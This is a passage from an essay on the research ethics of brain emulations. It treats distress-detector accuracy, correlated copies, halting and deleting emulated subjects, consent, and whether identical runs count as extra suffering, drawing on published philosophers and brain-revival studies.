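The investigators had expected the monitor to do better, but it did slightly worse, a difference that chance could explain. The monitor can still be useful. In 2004, Paul Myles and colleagues published an earlier trial, B-Aware, which compared it with routine care in about 2,500 high-risk patients and found 2 cases of awareness with the monitor and 11 without.

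These trials compared ways of giving an anaesthetic, and 13 cases are far too few to measure how often the monitor misses awareness. But the monitor had advantages that an emulation's distress marker would lack, because engineers developed it on thousands of living people and investigators could check it by asking the patients. Even that check is incomplete, because interviews find only awareness that patients remember.

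The monitor's misses do not cast much doubt on the BrainEx result. They occurred in surgical patients whose brains were active in a way that looked like unconsciousness, while the pig brains showed no brain-wide electrical activity. An emulated mouse would be much more like the patients, because its simulated brain would be active.

The success of the gas alarm suggests another kind of rule for emulations. The gas reading measures what doctors are giving the patient, not how the brain responds. A laboratory could likewise limit the stressor, for example by capping the strength of a simulated electric shock and the total time any run spends under it. The limit would not show whether the emulation was suffering, but it would not depend on a marker either. A committee could base it on what animal laboratories permit with live mice.

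### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, generously, that a laboratory has a good distress detector. It raises an alarm in 90% of the checks in which the emulation is in distress (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the checks in which it isn't (its specificity). Suppose also that the emulation is in distress in 1% of checks. Out of 10,000 checks:

- 100 involve distress, and the detector catches 90 of them
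- 9,900 do not, and the detector raises a false alarm in 495 of them
- the detector raises 585 alarms in all, of which 90, or 15%, are right

Most of the detector's alarms are false because calm checks far outnumber distressed ones. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common distress is.

| Checks that involve distress | Alarms that are right | Silent checks that miss distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
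| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

At the rate of awareness in the surgical trials, about 0.2%, only 3.5% of this detector's alarms would be correct. Distress should be far more common in an experiment designed to frighten the emulation, so an alarm should be far more likely to be correct. Nobody would know which row of the table applied to the first emulated mouse.

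A second alarm helps only if its errors have a different cause from the first's. If they do, two alarms in a row raise the probability of distress from 1% to 77%. But if a fault in the model set off the first alarm, the fault will probably still be there at the next check. If the first detector measures the firing of neurons, adding one that measures something else, such as simulated stress hormones, would provide better evidence than running the first detector twice.

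The 15% figure also assumes that the emulation feels the state the detector recognises. The argument that functional markers mean roughly the same thing in a good copy as in the original supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. If the committee thinks there is a one in ten chance that the emulation feels anything, the chance that a given alarm indicates real suffering falls to about 1.5%.

Halting at every alarm can be justified even if few alarms are real. If 15% are real, there are 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so halting is worthwhile if ignoring real distress is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless halt. If 1.5% are real, it has to be 64 times as bad. Both conditions seem easy to meet for a one-day halt, but a single alarm could hardly justify abandoning a project.

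The laboratory would have to measure the detector's accuracy before it could do these calculations. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points, it would need around 100 cases in which it knows that the subject is in distress, and somebody would have to cause that distress.

### Ten copies from one snapshot

Running ten copies of one snapshot does little to make up for a shortage of subjects. The copies have the same wiring, memories and scanning flaws, so their results will mostly agree and the later copies will add little evidence.

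Averaging many results is useful because independent errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors don't. If each result has variance σ² and any two results correlate at ρ, the average of n results has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent runs the variance would be σ²/n. So n correlated runs carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten copies whose results correlate at 0.9, this is 10/9.1, or about 1.1 runs.

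| Correlation between copies | Ten copies are worth | A thousand copies are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 runs | 1,000 runs |
| 0.1 | 5.3 runs | 9.9 runs |
| 0.5 | 1.8 runs | 2.0 runs |
| 0.9 | 1.1 runs | 1.1 runs |

Nobody knows the real correlation. If the laboratory repeated everything exactly, including the random background activity, the correlation would be 1. Changing the random numbers would lower it, and starting from snapshots taken on different simulated days would probably lower it further.

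Correlation between copies can make a stopping rule much less effective. The rule in the earlier ten-run example, which ends a series at the second marked run, has about a 76% chance of catching an experiment that causes distress in 25% of runs, assuming the runs are independent. Suppose instead that all the copies share a single result in nine batches out of ten and behave independently in the tenth, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The chance then falls to 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75.6% = 30%.

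Counting each copy as a separate run can also lead to the opposite mistake. In the same example, if all ten copies were marked, the running score would reach nearly ten million, far past its limit of 20, although the laboratory would have learned little more than from one marked run. Its charter should count a batch of copies as one run.

Correlation between copies has one advantage for the subjects. Under these assumptions, if the first copy shows the marker, a second has at least a 90% chance of showing it too. The laboratory therefore has a strong reason to run one copy alone and not to start the other nine if that run goes badly. Running all ten together would expose ten copies to the stressor and produce only about as much evidence as one run. Whether ten copies suffer ten times as much as one is a separate question.

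Independent evidence has to come from other brains. The 32 treated brains in the Yale study came from 32 pigs, and Bexorg's 700 came from 700 people. Nair-Collins considers it a flaw that nobody controlled how the pigs' injuries and stress varied. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to learn how brains recover, but the variety also means that one animal's peculiarity could not have affected every result. A second emulated mouse would need a second map, which would be so expensive that the first committee will almost certainly have only one animal to work with.

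### What could replace the control group

The laboratory could record the original animal's brain while it is alive and compare the emulation with the recording. Guo and colleagues similarly recorded each pig's brain waves under sedation before the operation. Recording under sedation gives a good baseline for brain waves but a poor one for distress. To learn what distress looks like in this particular mouse, the laboratory would have to frighten or hurt it while recording, and then kill it to make the map. If the emulation was meant to spare a live mouse that experience, making the recording would inflict it anyway. Recordings also cover only some of the mouse's neurons, and the emulation's marker might depend on neurons that were not recorded.

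A run without the stressor is in some ways a better comparison than the control group in any trial. Patients in a placebo group are different people from those who get the treatment, but an emulated mouse and its unstressed copy start in exactly the same state, so any systematic difference between them must come from the stressor. With several pairs, the laboratory could separate that difference from random variation. The correlation between copies is an advantage here, because subtracting one result from the other cancels whatever the two runs share.

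That comparison can show that a stressor sets off the marker, but not that the marker indicates distress. It also fails if the emulation is already in distress, as a rough copy might be, because the two runs would look alike. The laboratory could then correctly report that its experiment had no effect on welfare, even though both copies were in distress. The control run also creates another subject that may suffer, solely for comparison.

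Two further comparisons might carry less risk. The laboratory could run the emulation under a simulated anaesthetic and check that the marker disappears. It could also run the emulation with its connections randomly shuffled. A shuffled network presumably feels nothing, so any alarm it triggers is probably false. Neither comparison would fully validate a marker. The anaesthetic might suppress the marker without suppressing the feeling, and a shuffled network behaves so differently from a calm mouse that its false-alarm rate may not carry over.

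| Comparison | What it could show | What it leaves open | Who might be harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings from the original animal | How distress looks in that brain | Whether the emulation's activity means the same | The live animal |
| Run without the stressor | What the stressor changes | Whether both runs are in distress | A second copy |
| Run under simulated anaesthetic | Whether the marker can fall silent | Whether the feeling stops too | A copy, if the anaesthetic fails |
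| Shuffled wiring | False alarms in a network that presumably feels nothing | False alarms in a calm mouse | Probably nobody |

The entries in the table are inferences, but the same difficulty arose with the pig brains. None of the Yale team's comparison groups could show what returning awareness would look like, because all of them were dead brains with flat traces. Farahany and colleagues suggest running the system on mice or rats with and without the blockers to find out what the blockers were doing. That would answer the question, but only by risking awareness in the animals that didn't receive them.

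Animal researchers choose smaller animals to limit harm, and an emulation laboratory could likewise test its marker first on the simplest model that might show it. The laboratory could also run the shuffled and anaesthetised versions before the unstressed one. If the marker fires constantly in shuffled networks or continues under anaesthetic, the laboratory can reject it without running the emulation awake.

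## What stopping does when the subject is the experiment

When the arrhythmia committee dropped encainide and flecainide, the patients stopped taking the pills and went back to their own doctors. An emulated mouse has no life outside the experiment, because the program that runs the experiment also runs the mouse. A committee that stops the experiment therefore stops the mouse too. Automatic halts, and rules that would interrupt 40% of harmless series, are reasonable only if a halt does the mouse little or no harm.

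### Halting, resuming, restoring and deleting

The nearest precedent for a halt comes from surgery. To repair some aneurysms (bulges in an artery that may burst), surgeons cool the patient's brain to about 10°C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, an essay in favour of mind uploading, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) writes that neurons stop communicating at that temperature, and that hundreds of reports describe patients who led high-functioning lives afterwards. Few people would say that these patients died and somebody else woke up. Halting an emulation is arguably less disruptive, since a snapshot keeps the exact pattern of activity, while a cold brain has to restart from its structure.

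But the surgeons intend to wake the patient within the hour, and a laboratory may have no plan to restart the emulation. Halting and ending differ only in intention, so a halt can become an end without anyone deciding on it, if a grant runs out or the only person who remembers the project leaves.

Resuming a halted run may be the worst thing a laboratory could do to a subject in distress, though it sounds like the mildest. A patient who stops taking a harmful drug can begin to recover, but an emulated mouse can't recover while it is halted because nothing in it changes. If the program halts the run at the peak of the animal's fear, the animal will feel that same fear when the run resumes, whether a day or a century later. A committee that reads the logs overnight and lets the run continue unchanged therefore spares the animal none of that fear.

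Restoring an earlier snapshot loses whatever came after it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths". Death is bad, he says, because it may involve suffering and because it stops experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation destroyed and restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which does not seem as bad.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. The new Shriya feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August, which is a bit like amnesia. The loss would be much worse if the backup were ten years old, and close to ordinary death if it dated from when she was five. Schwitzgebel wonders whether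 death would then be a matter of degree.

He also gives a reason to doubt that amnesia is the right description. Suppose someone had installed the March backup in a second body immediately, and the two Shriyas had lived separate lives until the accident. The second would not have forgotten what the first did in July, because she was never there. The actual case differs only in that the backup was installed later.

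A committee can judge a restored run without deciding whether the restored mouse is the same mouse. If a laboratory frightens a mouse for an hour and then restores the snapshot from before, either the mouse has forgotten the hour or the mouse that lived through it is gone. The fear happened in both cases, just as pain during surgery happens even if the patient can't remember it. Restoring does help if a bad run has left the animal permanently nervous, because it brings back a calm one. A charter could accept restoring as a treatment and still record the hour as one of distress.

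How serious a deletion is depends on which other copies remain. If the laboratory deletes the final state of a one-hour run but keeps the starting snapshot, only that hour is lost, whereas deleting the last remaining snapshot loses everything. Schwitzgebel adds that deleting a person's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it, because it puts her at risk, though he doesn't say how serious the wrong is. So a laboratory could apparently wrong an emulated person by deleting her old backups, even while she is running happily.

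| Act | What the subject notices | What is lost | Whether anyone can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halting with a snapshot | Nothing | Time in the outside world | Yes, by resuming |
| Resuming | The next moment, in the same state as before | Nothing | Another halt is possible, but what the subject has felt stays felt |
| Restoring an earlier snapshot | At most an unexplained gap | Everything since that snapshot | Only if the laboratory saved the later state too |
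| Deleting | Nothing | That state, or the whole subject if no other snapshot exists | No |

### Patients nobody may switch off

Sandberg expects that early scans of human brains may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. He argues, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, that if it is wrong to switch off a biological person in some condition, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might then end up with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources, contribute nothing to improving the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

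Saving the emulation's state when halting it answers part of this worry. A halted patient takes up disk space but needs no care, feels nothing, and can be stored until there is a cure. By Sandberg's account of why death is bad, a halt isn't a death, because it stops experience only temporarily. He is still unsure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one. In his 2013 talk, reported by Gizmodo, he asked the same question about emulations whose existence is not worth experiencing, or who can't express their wishes.

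His hesitation seems justified. Some people with brain damage enjoy their lives, and storing an emulated patient because she is expensive to run would take that enjoyment away, much as sedating a hospital patient to save on nurses would. A cure also becomes less likely with time. Once a laboratory has a better scan, it has little reason to spend years repairing an early failure, and after half a century of storage the patient is better off than a deleted one only because somebody could still change their mind. The cure might even amount to a replacement. Schwitzgebel thinks a restored person can have small imperfections, but that with large ones she would merely resemble the original. Filling the gaps in a badly damaged emulation with parts of a later scan could easily change her that much.

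So a halt suits a patient who is suffering and can't say what she wants, but it is much harder to defend for one who is content or asks to keep running. George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article, proposed in 2010 that conscious humanlike emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will. A committee that halts a run at the first alarm would regularly violate that right. Halting for a day in a suspected emergency may be a tolerable exception, since doctors sometimes treat a delirious patient who objects, but storing the emulation indefinitely is not.

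There may also be more moral patients than finished emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and corrects her by trial and error. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her mental life resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before she thinks coherently. If the company saved good versions and discarded bad ones, it could have deleted many damaged patients before it had anything it would call an experiment.

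### Who could consent

Participants can leave a clinical trial at any time without giving a reason. Mice have never had that right, and an emulated mouse would be no worse off. A laboratory could do slightly better by building an exit into the simulated cage and treating its use as a refusal, but that wouldn't work for experiments that depend on the animal being unable to escape.

Even a mind that might be capable of consenting can't be asked before it exists. Martine Rothblatt, founder of the Terasem Movement, which promotes preserving human minds in software, addresses this in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. She argues that nobody can consent before being born, so someone else has to consent on the newborn's behalf. Parents do this implicitly, and an ethics committee could do it explicitly for a software mind, as medical review boards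 already do for people who can't consent. Whoever consents must have the patient's best interests in mind and not be mainly concerned with the success of the experiment.

Rothblatt's comparison with parents works for creating a software mind that will go on to live a decent life, but it is much weaker for creating one to take part in an experiment. Parents consent to a child's whole life, whereas a committee approving an emulation for a study of depression would be consenting to the depression and perhaps to little else. By Rothblatt's test, the committee could hardly consent unless the emulation would get something worthwhile afterwards. A different committee should monitor the run, because the one that consented would have a reason to think its decision was right.

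Consciousness could also appear partway through an experiment, in a system its makers thought felt nothing. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, points out that experiments to find out whether a system is conscious may harm it, and that nobody can guarantee conscious systems won't emerge by accident. He proposes protections that come in degrees. American rules for emergency research offer a usable model. Doctors may enrol an unconscious patient under strict conditions, but they must inform the patient as soon as feasible, and the patient can then leave the study. An emulated person who becomes able to answer questions during a run is in roughly that position, and the laboratory should stop and ask whether she wants to continue.

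Her answer is still needed if she is a copy of a volunteer, even if she remembers signing the consent form. If she is the same person as the donor, she has the donor's right to change her mind, and if she is somebody new, she never agreed to anything. Emma, whose brain is an average of thousands of others, has no single donor whose consent she could inherit.

The donor may change his mind too. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether a donor could retract his upload once it is functioning as a separate individual. Volunteers for the Human Genome Project could not remove their DNA from the public database, but a donor who regretted his upload would be worse off, because ethics rules might forbid anyone to switch it off. They suggest a long training period, like the one NASA gave its astronauts, so that doubters drop out before the scan. They would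 also apply the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of medical research ethics, to work on the emulation, because they would treat it as identifiable human data. That would protect the emulation much as the law protects the donor's medical records. A donor should probably be able to forbid new copies, but he should have no power to delete an emulation that is running as a separate person.

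An emulated person who withdraws from an experiment must be able to keep running, in surroundings she would choose, rather than simply being switched off. A patient who leaves a trial goes home. If an emulated person can choose only between the experiment and storage, her agreement means very little, because by refusing she loses everything she has.

An emulated person's consent may not protect her. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that makers could engineer a mind to agree, or copy one unusually compliant individual into an enormous exploited underclass. A researcher could also restore her from a snapshot after each refusal and ask again differently. If she would agree one time in five, depending on her mood and how he puts the question, the chance of at least one yes in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The version who says yes remembers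 none of the refusals. A charter should therefore treat one refusal as binding for every copy started from the same snapshot.

According to Live Science, it is an open question whether an emulated person may volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment if the laboratory will delete the copy that suffers and carry on from a backup. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid such experiments, although Sandberg notes that ideas about unacceptable risk have changed before. The right to withdraw complicates the plan. The copy in pain may no longer care that another version of her will be fine tomorrow, and if she asks to stop, the laboratory has to stop. It would then also be responsible for a second person who doesn't want to be deleted.

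### Whether identical copies add up

Laboratories will want more runs, and a committee has to decide whether each one adds to the harm. In a paper on duplicate brains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom's ethical argument for Duplication starts with somebody who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person would be any less bad because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological evidence suggests, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing anyone does could then cause new pain or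 pleasure, and it is more reasonable to reject Unification than to accept that.

He also argues that we could learn very little from measurements if identical experiences counted only once, however many people had them. Space has a faint background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees because something went wrong, but far more will measure it correctly, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If duplicate experiences didn't count, the correct readings would no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

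The arguments from an infinite universe work only if the universe is infinite, which nobody has established, and a defender of Unification might find another way to avoid the conclusion. Bostrom's torture case doesn't depend on cosmology, which probably makes it more persuasive. Bostrom and Shulman also say, without much argument, that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one.

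It is less obvious what counts as two runs. Bostrom imagines slicing a computer's copper wires lengthwise, sliding insulation into the cut and then pulling the halves apart. He thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond separately to a different input. If the halves rejoin after every basic component, there is still only one stream. This could matter in practice, because some systems do every calculation twice to catch errors. On Bostrom's account, two machines that each run the whole emulation and compare results at the end would contain two mice, while a machine that merges its duplicate results after each tiny operation would contain one. A laboratory might therefore double the suffering in a run by using the first kind of error checking.

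In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines a computer that can give an emulated woman, Alice, a worthwhile life. Running her life N times may be N times as valuable as running it once, or it may be worth roughly the same, since only one life is lived, in a physically unusual way. It may also matter whether the lives run at the same time on different computers or one after another on the same computer. Copying Alice takes one brain scan, while emulating N different people takes N. Kent makes the lives exactly identical by isolating the computer and feeding every run the same string of random numbers.

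A laboratory would rarely run an exact repeat, because it would learn nothing. Once it changes the random numbers or the starting state, the brains are no longer in identical states, so Unification in its strict form doesn't apply. Bostrom's dispute matters in some less obvious cases, but it makes little difference to a committee deciding whether to allow ten more informative runs. The committee should count all ten as harmful on either view.

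| What the laboratory does | If identical runs add up | If they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replays a painful run exactly, to check its log | The pain happens again | No extra pain |
| Repeats the run with new random numbers | More pain | More pain, because the runs differ |
| Gives ten identical copies a good life afterwards | Ten times the benefit | The benefit of one |

The first row matters for auditing. An outside analyst could check a laboratory's log by replaying the run, but if Duplication is right, the replay hurts the subject again. It would be better to save the emulation's state often enough during the original run that no replay is needed.

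A committee unsure between the views can take a weighted average. If it gives Unification a 30% chance, ten exact copies of a painful run count as 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 painful runs. Kent also mentions nearly identical lives. If these counted for less than the lives of strangers, a laboratory could argue that almost every repeat should count for less. A cautious committee would reject that argument for suffering, since wrongly rejecting it would only mean refusing a few runs unnecessarily.

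### What the charter would have to promise

A trial's charter can leave the patients' later care to their doctors, but a charter for emulations would have to arrange that care, beginning with storage. The laboratory should keep the starting snapshot and the final state of every run in at least two places, with money set aside in case it closes. If a mouse emulation has 100 billion connections and the strength of each takes four bytes, one snapshot is 400 gigabytes. A ten-run series would leave eleven snapshots, counting the starting one, for a total of 4.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A more detailed model would need more storage, and a human brain perhaps a thousand times more, but for a mouse the cost is trivial compared with even the lowest estimated cost of the map.

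Storing an emulated mouse carries a risk of theft. Bostrom and Shulman point out that with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping, and a thief could run a stolen mouse under any conditions he liked. By the reasoning behind humane endpoints, deleting a mouse whose distress nobody can relieve might sometimes be kinder than keeping it. The charter could allow deletion with the committee's agreement, but it should not let the laboratory decide alone, because deletion also destroys evidence.

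If a run is never resumed, a subject halted at its worst moment has that as its last experience, and anyone who later starts the snapshot restarts the subject in distress. Relieving the distress before halting would avoid this, but relief takes simulated time, during which the subject still suffers, while a halt works immediately. The laboratory should probably halt at once, decide on the relief while nothing is running, and then resume briefly with the stressor gone and a virtual painkiller or sedative in place. Once the distress marker has stayed low for a while, the laboratory can save a second, calm state for storage. If the marker doesn't fall within a few simulated minutes, the laboratory should halt again and ask the committee.

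The duty to resume the emulation on better terms would take the most computing. For a mouse, it would mean a simulated cage with bedding, company and no experiments. A laboratory mouse lives for about two years. If the laboratory owed the animal a full life after each of ten one-hour runs, it would have to simulate 20 years, which would take more than 17,000 times as much computing as the runs themselves. If the emulation ran a thousand times slower than a real brain, one two-year life would take two thousand years.

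That gives some support to the objection that such duties would make any run too costly to start. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators about to gas a sealed building. One hears what might be a knock from inside, and the other says that if he isn't sure, they should start fumigating. Bostrom, like Long and Resnik on resuscitated brains, thinks uncertainty is a reason for cheap precautions. Storage is clearly such a precaution, and so is relief, once somebody has built the virtual drugs, but twenty years of computing for a mouse that may feel nothing is not.

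Laboratories don't owe live mice a retirement, and usually kill them when an experiment ends. A rule that gave emulated mice a retirement could, like a moratorium, send researchers back to live ones. The rule would be much less expensive if laboratories owed one good life per series instead of one per run. The ten copies separated only an hour earlier, so on Schwitzgebel's graded view of death, continuing one and storing the other nine loses very little. The laboratory could also store a mouse until computing is cheap, much as Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems that people had to restrict for safety, so that later generations can compensate them. A laboratory that still wanted to continue all ten lives would have a reason to make fewer copies, which would lose little evidence because ten copies provide barely more than one.

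These savings are much harder to justify for an emulated person. She can want to go on living, and she may not accept another copy's life as a substitute for her own. Bradley and Saad think the risk of mistreating such beings creates a strong presumption against making them until people have worked out how to treat them properly. That presumption seems clearly to apply when a laboratory can't pay for her life after the experiment. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would need 50,000 years of computing to live another fifty. The laboratory could store her until computers are fast enough, but she would be relying on strangers to restart her long after everyone who promised to do so had died. The objection is therefore correct for an early human emulation, and nobody should start the run.
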